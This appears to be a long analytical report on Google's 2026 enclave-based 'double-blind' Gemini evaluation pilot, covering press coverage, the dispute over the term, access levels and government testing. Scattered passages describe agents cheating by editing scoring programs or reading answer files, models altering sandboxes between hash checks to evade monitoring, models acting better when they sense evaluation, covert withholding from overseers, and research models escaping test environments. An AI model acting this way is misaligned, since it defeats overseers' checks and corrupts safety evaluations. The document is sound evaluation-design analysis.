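Gigazine, a Japanese technology news site, covered the pilot in Japanese and English on 28 August 2026, the day after Google's announcement. It presented the method as a way to stop AI models and the companies behind them from cheating in tests, and connected it to an earlier Gigazine story about AI agents that had cheated. It also said developers and evaluators could now both take part in tests without security risk.

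### Gigazine's account against the originals

Gigazine was right that the method is meant to protect both sides at once, and that a company cannot train on prompts it never sees. Its story focuses on cheating, while Google's own account also covers accidents. Isaac and colleagues compare a contaminated model to a student who "accidentally" peeks at the exam questions, and Trask and colleagues want to prevent accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. The pilot did much more to prevent accidents than to prevent cheating authorised by Google's leadership, which was the threat it handled worst.

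The mistake was partly understandable, because Trask and colleagues themselves begin with Meta's testing of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. However, hidden prompts would not have prevented that testing.

The connection with cheating agents is more misleading. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs and opening files. It can cheat without having seen the questions beforehand, by finding the answers on the test machine or editing the program that marks its work. Hiding the prompts from Google doesn't prevent this. An enclave without internet access would keep an agent from looking up answers online, but any offline computer would do the same.

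Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might one day help with misbehaving models. They speculate that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox (the restricted area it runs in) or its harness (the program that gives it tasks), the enclave's hash would stop matching the attestation and the machine would halt at once. But the attestation they describe would not do this on its own. It records the software only as it loads, so it would miss a model that changed the code later, just as it would miss an administrator who logged in remotely. To detect such changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software throughout the test. Even then, it would not catch an agent that only read an answer file, because reading a file does not change the software.

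Gigazine's claim about security risk is too strong, but it closely resembles Google's own. Isaac and colleagues write that outside organisations can now test advanced models "without compromising data sovereignty or security". Trask and colleagues write more cautiously of "minimizing the danger" to trade secrets and benchmarks. They also admit that AVERI had to rely on Google in several ways, which Gigazine did not mention.

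Gigazine also left out the Singapore test and the 2024 trial with Anthropic. Omitting the 2024 trial matters less, because that trial used only public material. The Singapore test was easy to miss because Google named the Singapore institute as a partner in its announcement but didn't explain that there were two separate tests. Journalists could learn that only from the technical report or OpenMined's post.

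### Other news coverage

The Decoder, an AI news site, presented the pilot as a response to distrust of benchmarks. That describes the problem better than cheating does, because people can distrust a score without anyone having cheated. The critics of OpenAI's FrontierMath score, for example, had no evidence that the company had trained on the problems.

*Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026), published by TechRepublic, described a "cryptographic wall" meant to ensure that models have not already seen the test material. This description and Google's comparison with a student who peeks both get the timing slightly wrong, because a model's weights do not change while it takes a test. No model had processed AVERI's prompts before, so unless somebody had leaked them earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could not have learned them, and its first score would have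 been equally uncontaminated if AVERI had used the ordinary API. Using the API would have endangered the next test, because Google might have trained a later Gemini on the logged prompts. The enclave guards against this, much as a rule against taking exam papers home keeps next year's students from studying them.

Several short reports mostly repeated Google's announcement. DoNews published *谷歌推出全球首个AI模型双盲评估机制* ("Google launches the world's first double-blind evaluation mechanism for AI models", 2026) in China on the evening of 27 August. According to a note at the end, an AI model generated the text. Isaac and colleagues write that the method "helps prevent" contamination, but DoNews writes that its purpose is to eliminate contamination. DoNews also reports that Google called the pilot an important exploration of trustworthy AI governance. That statement is not in Google's announcement,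 where Google only hopes that the pilot "establishes a new frontier for model oversight".

News18a carried a similar report in English. It uses Google's phrase that the data and the model "remain private to their respective owners", and repeats the claim about data sovereignty and security, which it attributes to Google. Several reports like these could easily all be based on one company blog post, so they do not independently confirm that the method worked or that it was the first of its kind.

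Runtimewire was more critical, complaining that the participants had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the method's security, its results or the independence of the testing. It is right about the results, since nobody published a score, but only partly right about security. Trask and colleagues name the hardware and the main software, and they admit the most important weak points. An expert can therefore tell where a leak might occur, but not how hard it would be to cause one, because the report describes no attempt to break the system.

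The technical report lists its authors' employers and discloses that AVERI helped write the hazard criteria, which gives readers some basis for judging the evaluators' independence. It does not cover who funds the evaluators or which of them accept free use of Google's models. Readers have to gather that from other sources, as MINT Research did for AVERI.

### Why a secret test can still be a poor test

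The website QUASA objected that a secret test can still be a bad one, even if the enclave works perfectly. It referred to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks that examines their construct validity, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. A spelling test, for example, has little construct validity as a measure of writing talent, even if the teacher keeps the word list secret.

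The review makes eight recommendations, only one of which is to prepare for contamination. It also recommends that a benchmark's makers define what the benchmark is supposed to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, use statistics to compare models, and analyse the errors, all of which they would still have to do themselves if they used an enclave.

Suppose a safety test consists of 500 dangerous requests and counts every refusal as a pass. A model that refuses everything, including a question about how to store bleach safely, scores 100%. A model that refuses 480 of the dangerous requests but answers harmless questions properly scores 96%. The first model ranks higher although it does not distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Adding some harmless requests to the test and counting refusals of them as failures would change the ranking, but keeping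 the questions secret would not.

QUASA's objection is compatible with Google's aim, since secrecy does help a good test stay good. The objection is a warning against reading too much into the announcement. Isaac and colleagues move quickly there from the danger of leaked questions to the need for benchmarks that "accurately reflect a model's true capabilities and safety", but preventing leaks meets only part of that need.

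Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*, written for people who choose AI tools for workplaces, similarly warns that the pilot "does not validate every model or every business use case". For example, an office that wants a model to summarise contracts would learn little from a test of whether Gemini refuses to describe weapons, even if AVERI had published the result. It would do better to write test questions based on its own contracts.

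The double-blind method also removes a useful check on a test's quality. In an ordinary API test, the developer can read the prompts and answers, so it can dispute a reported violation by arguing that the question was ambiguous or that the judge misread the answer. Google has an interest in making such objections, but some might be correct. In the pilot, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, so it could not check AVERI's judgements.

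An evaluator could restore part of this check by showing the developer a small random sample of its prompts after the test, with the answers and marks. If it revealed 20 of 1,000 prompts, it would lose 2% of its benchmark. If the developer then showed that five of the 20 marks were wrong, readers would have good reason to doubt the rest. The evaluator could also show a larger sample to a third party that trains no models. That would keep the prompts from the developer, but everyone would have to trust the third party.

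### Comment from specialists

Few specialists outside the project appear to have commented publicly on the pilot by early December 2026. MINT Research gave one of the more informative outside accounts. The pilot tested a small, year-old model and produced no public score to argue about, and many of the people who know most about this kind of testing are among the technical report's 30 authors, so the lack of comment does not necessarily reflect doubt about the method.

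The wider problem has drawn more discussion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published in September 2026, is about how to make outside evaluations useful now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access. Its title would be a fair comment on the pilot. AVERI's access to Gemini without exposing its own prompts was an achievement, but the public got no evidence about how safe Gemini is.

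In October, Quanta Magazine interviewed Moritz Hardt, the author of a new book on benchmarks (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but that researchers can fix them. If he is right, protecting benchmarks from leaks is worthwhile but not enough.

### The dispute over "double-blind"

The clearest expert criticism came from Stella Biderman of the AI research group EleutherAI, who objected to the pilot's name. She said that "double blind" means something else in science and that the pilot's set-up does not reduce the biases that double-blind trials are designed to address. Biderman co-wrote the study of contamination from leaked tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, which Andrew Trask and colleagues cite in their case for secret testing. Trask replied to her that enclaves could provide a benefit similar to that of a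 double-blind trial.

In a typical double-blind drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got which. Otherwise, patients who expect to improve might report feeling better, and doctors who believe in the drug might see an improvement that is not there. In double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The table compares these arrangements with the pilot.

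| Person or organisation | What they do not know | What they do know | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in a drug trial | Whether they are taking the drug or the placebo | That they are in a trial | To keep expectations from affecting how they feel or what they report |
| Doctor assessing the patient | Whether the patient is taking the drug or the placebo | The patient's symptoms | To keep expectations from affecting the assessment |
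| Reviewer of a paper | Who wrote it | The paper's contents | To keep the author's reputation from affecting the verdict |
| Author of a paper | Who is reviewing it | The reviewers' comments | To let reviewers be frank |
| Google in the pilot | The prompts and the answers | Who is running the test, and on which model | To keep the prompts out of later training |
| Evaluator in the pilot | The model's weights and some of its code | That the model is Gemini, and how it answers | To protect Google's trade secrets |

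Biderman is right about the evaluator. AVERI's staff knew that every answer they judged came from Gemini, so their opinions of Google could have influenced their marking. Hiding the weights from them did not prevent this, because people don't read a model's weights and are unlikely to be biased by them.

Such bias could matter a good deal in safety tests, where many answers are hard to classify. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers clearly break the rules and another 40 are borderline. A judge who expects Gemini to be safe might excuse all the borderline answers and report a violation rate of 3%, while one who expects it to be unsafe might count them all and report 7%. Nothing suggests that AVERI's staff were biased, but the pilot's procedure would not have kept any bias from affecting their judgments.

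Trask has a better case for calling the developer blind. A drug trial keeps information from patients because they might behave differently if they had it, and the pilot kept the prompts from Google for a similar reason. AI researchers already use "blind" in this sense. NIST's AITE programme, for example, tests models on what it calls blind data. By that standard, only Google was blinded, because what the pilot kept from the other side was a trade secret.

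AI researchers also use "blind" in Biderman's sense. Chatbot Arena hides the names of two models until a user has voted for one of them. VentureBeat reported on blind tests by the research company Prolific, in which people rated models and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% for trust, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5. A reader who knows about tests like these could reasonably expect a "double-blind" test of Gemini to be a stricter version of them.

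At least one newsletter, AI Builders Digest (2026), made this mistake. It said that human raters had scored the answers without knowing which company's model had written them, and that Google had borrowed the idea from drug trials. None of this happened in the pilot. The newsletter also argued that if such tests became standard, the benchmarks engineers use to choose a model would "actually mean something". Its readers would have come away believing that Google had dealt with biased judges, a problem the pilot did not try to solve.

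Evaluators could add the missing kind of blinding quite easily. AVERI could have run the same prompts on a model with public weights, using its own computers, and had somebody mix those answers with Gemini's and remove the names before the judges saw them. This would not have exposed any prompts to Google or required a second developer. With several developers taking part, an enclave could run every model on the same prompts, release the answers under code numbers, and reveal which model was which only after the judges had submitted their marks. Such a test would provide the benefit Trask has in mind much more fully than the pilot did.

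Blinding would still be imperfect, because models have recognisable writing habits. AI Builders Digest, although wrong about the pilot, sensibly points out that raters can come to prefer a style they associate with a particular model. Asking judges to guess the source of each answer after marking it would show how well the blinding had worked. If they named the right model no more often than chance, their opinions of the company probably had little effect on the marks.

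Medical researchers have found the term "double-blind" unclear even in their own field. Under the CONSORT guidelines, the standard for reporting clinical trials, a report should state exactly who did not know which treatment each patient received. The same practice would have prevented most of the confusion about the pilot. Isaac and colleagues do state plainly that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts, but well below a headline that suggests something else. OpenMined puts "double-blind" in quotation marks in parts of its post. In their abstract, Trask and colleagues use "mutual secrecy", a more accurate term that would not have led anyone to imagine a panel of human raters.

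## What the method could change for independent and government testing

Hiding the questions removes only one of the obstacles for outside evaluators. Many evaluators also get little time with a closed model and little information about how the developer trained it, and can examine only its answers. The value of the pilot's method for a particular test depends on which of these obstacles limits that test.

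### How much outsiders get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. With grey-box access, they can also see some internal signals, such as the probability of each output token, and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). White-box access lets them see and change everything the model computes. The paper combines model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matches them to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

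| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds | AVERI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers and written reasoning from several versions, including one without safety training; filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities | Internal activity, custom training methods | Answers from one model |
| Information | System prompt, safeguards, outline of training topics, statements about the company's own tests | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | Full internal test reports, breakdown of training data | None reported, apart from some of the code |
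| Time | At least 20 working days | No change | More than 20 working days | Not stated |

AVERI's test fell short of AL1 in the first two rows, and the participants have not published enough to judge the third. The test may not belong on the scale, because the levels are meant for tests before release. Charnock and colleagues place evaluators below AL1 if they can test only a model that is already on the market, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been on the market for a year. But Google could put an unreleased model through the same procedure, so this was a limit of the pilot, not the method.

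The pilot helped the evaluator keep its questions private from the developer, which none of the three parts covers. Bucknall and colleagues consider this privacy equally important, because without it people may struggle to trust an evaluator's independence or its results. An evaluator with full white-box access could still expose every prompt to the developer, while AVERI hid all of its prompts but saw little besides answers.

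AVERI has a scale of its own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far people can rely on an audit of a whole company:

- **AAL-1** takes from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test several versions of one system through an API, see a limited amount of internal information, and largely take the company's word for the rest.
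- **AAL-2** takes months. Auditors get grey-box access, read internal safety documents, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests.
- **AAL-3** lasts for years. Auditors get white-box access and may examine any part of the company.
- **AAL-4** is continuous and aims to catch deliberate deception, with enough certainty to check compliance with a treaty between states.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought neither of those top levels was feasible yet.

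The Gemini test was not an AAL-1 audit either, since the published accounts mention no second version of the model, staff interviews or internal records. It carried out one part of such an audit, private testing for dangerous behaviour, and did so more securely than usual. The hardware attestation it used appears in the paper's plans for AAL-4, so the pilot tried an advanced tool on a simple task, which is a sensible way to develop it. The pilot also brought the tool closer to ordinary use. In January, Brundage and colleagues could report only that PySyft had run on small systems outside commercial production, whereas the pilot used Flash-Lite, which Google sells.

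The same paper warns against "portfolio blindness", or judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. Even a flawless secret test of Flash-Lite would reveal little about Google's larger models, its unreleased ones, or versions adapted for particular customers.

### Tests that would gain the most

Hidden questions are most useful to an evaluator that wants to reuse them. Suppose it tests two models on 1,000 prompts each, and the first gives 60 harmful answers and the second 40. If each model got a different set of prompts, the gap of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1 point, so luck could explain much of it. If both got the same set, the evaluator could compare their answers prompt by prompt. Suppose 35 prompts drew harmful answers from both models, 25 from only the first, and 5 from only the second. The standard error would then be about 0.5 points,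 and luck would be a much less plausible explanation for the gap.

The evaluator can repeat this comparison with next year's models only if neither company has kept this year's questions. If it has to write a new set each time, it loses the extra precision and the money it spent on the old set.

MLCommons will have to decide whether to keep the prompts that AVERI used in its reserve set. Strictly speaking, they no longer belong there, because a model has now processed them. MLCommons would show confidence in the enclave by keeping them, whereas if it retires them, the pilot will not have saved it any prompts.

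Some government tests have more at stake. If a cybersecurity agency tests whether a model can exploit an unpublished flaw in the software that runs water treatment plants, the prompt has to describe the software and perhaps the flaw. A leak would be harmful even if no model trained on the prompt, because anyone who read it would learn about the flaw. A large set of questions can also reveal what a government is worried about, for instance if 40 of them concern the same pathogen. Isaac and colleagues were therefore right to single out cybersecurity tests and government bodies as the cases where the method matters most.

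Keeping such questions secret makes it harder for the developer to fix its model, and encryption can't change that. If the agency finds that the model does help with the attack, the developer will want to see the prompt that exposed the problem. An ordinary evaluator could reveal a few prompts and write replacements, but the agency may be able to say only that the model is too helpful with attacks on industrial equipment. The developer would then have to find the weakness with its own prompts.

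The method is less convenient for testers who improvise. Many attempts to break a model's safeguards are conversations in which the tester reads each answer before deciding what to ask next. The seven steps better suit a fixed list of prompts that both sides approve for one run. An improvised test would need permission for many runs, and each run would release more of the model's output.

### Models too large for one chip

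Flash-Lite ran on a single H100, but the largest models could not. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need at least 13 chips. GPU servers commonly hold eight chips, so the evaluator would need two servers, with 1,280 gigabytes in total. That would leave 280 gigabytes for the working data the model builds up as it reads prompts and writes answers. At two bytes per weight, the weights would need 25 chips, or four servers.

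Google's newest models may well be in this range. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights, and they name clusters of many machines linked by encrypted connections as their next milestone.

Moving from one chip to a full server looks manageable, because the GLM-5.1 trial in June had already run a model with about 744 billion weights on eight GPUs in an enclave. At one byte per weight, the model would need 93 gigabytes per chip, more than an H100 holds, so the trial must have used chips with more memory or compressed the weights further.

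Using several servers is harder than using one. The evaluator has to check the software on every machine and make sure the machines encrypt what they send each other. Each machine handles the prompts in some form, so one machine with altered software could be enough to expose them. Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves and similar tools will have to become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

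Google could avoid moving its largest models to NVIDIA's chips by running the tests on the processors it designs itself, called TPUs. Its Private AI Compute service, which handles requests from phone apps, already runs partly on TPUs. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing that service, including its hardened TPU platform. But the double-blind design relies on the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer not colluding, and on a TPU Google would be both. Another part of the service, which NCC Group did not review, runs on AMD's enclave technology, so AMD would still vouch for some of the hardware. No outside company would vouch for the chip doing most of the model's calculation.

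### Agents that need tools or the internet

In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a report on a workshop about testing agents, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude that many existing tests suit agents poorly because agents act over long periods, affect their surroundings and pursue open-ended goals. The double-blind method also suits agents poorly. Its checking program examines code before the test starts, but an agent writes new commands during the test that nobody can approve in advance.

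An evaluator could instead put the agent's whole environment inside the enclave. A hacking test, for example, might include an imitation company network with several machines to attack. The agent could then run any command without reaching the outside world. But the evaluator and developer would have much more software to approve, and a flaw in any of it might let data out.

Tasks that need the live internet are harder to test this way. An agent working on a secret question about the water plant might search for the name of the plant's software, which would reveal part of the question to the search company. If a Gemini agent used Google Search, that company would be Google. The evaluator could load saved copies of selected web pages, which would work for many tasks but not for those that depend on current information or on interacting with real websites.

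Testers have good reasons to keep agents off the real internet. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the incidents. An enclave could help with verification if both sides approved a program that recorded everything the agent did and signed the record. But this would cover only the tests that a developer agreed to run in the enclave, and the incidents Holz describes involved the labs' own research models.

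### Whether an enclave would stop a model that changed its sandbox

An enclave hashes software only as it loads, which is a problem for Trask and colleagues' speculation that it would halt if a model altered its own sandbox. If an agent edited the scoring program 40 minutes into a test, the hash taken at the start would not change. An evaluator who requested a new attestation would get the old hash with a new nonce, and everything would appear to match.

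Intel's TDX has registers that software can add to while the machine is running, using the same kind of chained hashing as the start-up measurements. Software cannot erase an event once it is recorded. But the registers change only when a program detects an event and records it, so they would miss any change that the program missed. They also don't switch anything off, so somebody has to read the attestation and act on it.

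The pilot's measurements probably left out the weights, in which case changing the weights could not have affected the hash. A monitoring program could hash the weights repeatedly during a test. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing 1,000 gigabytes would take a little over eight minutes, and a model that changed something and restored it between checks would go undetected. Splitting the work among many processors would shorten the time between checks.

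A sandbox is harder to monitor this way because an agent is supposed to change it. Writing a program, saving a file or installing a tool alters its contents, so a hash of the whole sandbox would stop matching as soon as the agent did any work. The mismatch would show that something had changed, but not whether the agent had permission to change it.

Something close to the paper's idea could still work if the evaluator separated the parts that must stay fixed from the agent's workspace. The weights, the scoring program and the sandbox rules could sit in storage that the agent cannot write to. Linux's dm-verity feature already checks each block of a protected disk against stored hashes whenever a program reads it, and can shut the machine down if one does not match. The monitoring would have to run at a level that the agent could not reach. Ordinary servers can do all this too, but the enclave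 would add a way to prove to an outsider that these protections were in place when the test began.

None of this would catch an agent that misused a connection it was allowed to have. For example, an agent could attack another organisation's website through an approved browser without changing its own software.

### Tests that retrain the model or look inside it

Some evaluators want to fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if somebody removed its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that this gives a more reliable upper limit on its dangerous abilities than asking it questions. Fine-tuning also takes more memory, because a common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, compared with one or two for running the model. A model with 10 billion weights would therefore need about 160 gigabytes, or two H100s, before counting its working data. Methods that need less memory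 train only a small set of added weights.

A model fine-tuned to help with weapons is dangerous to keep, and so is its training data. If both stay inside an enclave, they become unreadable when the enclave shuts down, an advantage the pilot did not use. The developer would still have to approve training code that handles its weights and make sure the evaluator could not train the model to reveal secrets in its answers.

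Secrecy does little to address the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a post written with AVERI, reports that some models behave better when they think they are being evaluated. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the model's rate of covert actions, such as withholding information from its overseers, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

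Models do not always say so when they recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

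Keeping a prompt secret prevents a model from recognising it from memory, but the model can still identify it as a test if it is something nobody would ask otherwise. AVERI's prompts about weapons and cyberattacks may well have had this problem, and a judge who saw only the answers would have had little chance of detecting it.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need to see a model's raw reasoning and internal activity, and to be able to fine-tune the model. It also says that where a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Its post suggests that evaluators could get this access in isolated environments. Tinfoil (2026) shows the think tank Pour Demain's design for such an environment. The design would let auditors record and steer a model's internal activity while software restricts and monitors what they take out.

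Letting outsiders examine a closed model's internal activity may be a more important use of enclaves than hiding test questions, because it would give them evidence they cannot get through an API. A test like AVERI's gives them roughly the same answers as an API would, with better protection for the prompts. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no outside evaluator had yet piloted this kind of white-box access to a closed model, and Pour Demain's trial used a model with public weights.

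### What governments lack

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that CAISI has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

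CAISI therefore has access to the main American developers, in some respects deeper than AVERI had in the pilot. Because its tests concern national security, the need for secrecy could well be an obstacle. If it now has to send prompts through the developers' own systems, an enclave might let it ask questions it currently withholds. Because its access rests on agreements, it has less recourse if a company loses interest.

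Lack of time has been a more basic problem for the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute during the 2024 PySyft trial. According to Charnock and colleagues, it and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute has sometimes had deep access, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of known weaknesses.

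An enclave could make the time problem worse. If an evaluator has five working days and spends three on contracts and code review, only two are left for testing. Charnock and colleagues also complain that enclaves require everyone to be online at once, citing the 2024 trial. It would help if the two sides approved the contract and software once and afterwards changed only the model and the prompts. Secret prompts would be useful to the UK institute, but another two weeks with each model would probably help more.

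The European Union has more authority. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The Commission can also restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the models.

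On paper, the Commission has both authority and access. It still has to settle what good access means in practice and find people who can use it. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and treats 20 working days as enough for most tests, but it does not spell out the rest, which is why Charnock and colleagues wrote their three levels. Keeping the questions secret will matter more once the Commission starts testing, because a company that faces a fine has a stronger motive to study them than one that volunteered. A double-blind test could also make the result harder for either side to dispute, if the company has some way to challenge the marking.

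Illinois will depend on private auditors. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If these audits resemble the ones Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors will mostly read internal records, interview staff and check whether the company followed its own safety rules. Hidden prompts would help with only a small part of that work. The state will mainly need enough competent auditors who are independent of the companies they audit.

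The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) already disputes that independence, objecting that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. The complaint is fair about private tests, but "entirely" goes too far if it includes government tests such as CAISI's. The Federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

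Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even a detailed conflict-of-interest standard cannot deal with a developer's control over future access. In his invented example, an evaluator writes a favourable report because he worries that he will not be invited back if it is anything less than glowing. A double-blind test does not remove this pressure, because Google could still decide whether to invite AVERI back even though it could not read AVERI's prompts. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, deals with the problem more directly.

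### Whose machine the test runs on

A government with secret test questions might accept everything about the double-blind method except the machine's location. Even with an outside verifier and rebuildable software, the machine would be in Google's building, where Google's staff could physically reach it.

How long the material must stay secret also matters. A benchmark prompt needs protection for perhaps a few years, until evaluators replace the benchmark, but a question that describes a weakness in a country's power grid may need it for decades. Whoever runs the network can store the encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later if someone finds a flaw in the encryption or the chip. A cautious agency therefore has to consider whether the protection will hold in 2046 as well as whether it works today.

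Foreign governments also worry that a US court or agency might order Google, an American company, to cooperate in ways that a French or Japanese institute could not prevent. Many governments allow secret material only on computers they have approved themselves. Singapore's institute was willing to use Google's cloud for prompts about locally harmful content, but Singapore might not put military questions there.

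With a neutral host, the company that owns the model would not be the one that runs the machine. Google could then read the prompts only with help from the host or the chip maker, or by exploiting a flaw from outside. The technology does not seem to rule out a neutral host. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, and the pilot showed that at least one Gemini model can run on an NVIDIA chip, which other cloud companies also offer. Google's closed code would still have to be confined, and someone would have to replace Google's Confidential Space software with an equivalent that both sides trusted.

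The developer's risk would grow, however, because someone else would host its weights. Another big cloud company might be a rival in AI. If the government running the test were the host, it would have physical access to the machine and perhaps a strong interest in the weights, which could be worth far more than the prompts. Google might accept that arrangement with the US government but refuse it to almost anyone else. The best host would have no interest in either the weights or the prompts, which suggests a university, a specialised nonprofit or an international body.

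Governments already have a group that could agree on the terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026): Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It works on shared methods for evaluating AI and, as far as is publicly known, runs no testing centre. Tlaie and Farrell suggest a cooperative platform with common rules for access and data protection, and national bodies that accredit evaluators. A shared host could be part of such a platform and would spread the cost of hardware and legal work among several governments.

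If no host satisfies both sides, the machine could stay with the developer, guarded by outsiders. Brundage and colleagues' plans for AAL-4 include inspecting buildings at short notice and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. For a single test, a government could send its own staff to watch a sealed server from delivery until shutdown. That would be slow, expensive and far more than most benchmarks justify, but a government that already guards the questions this carefully at home might consider it a normal precaution.
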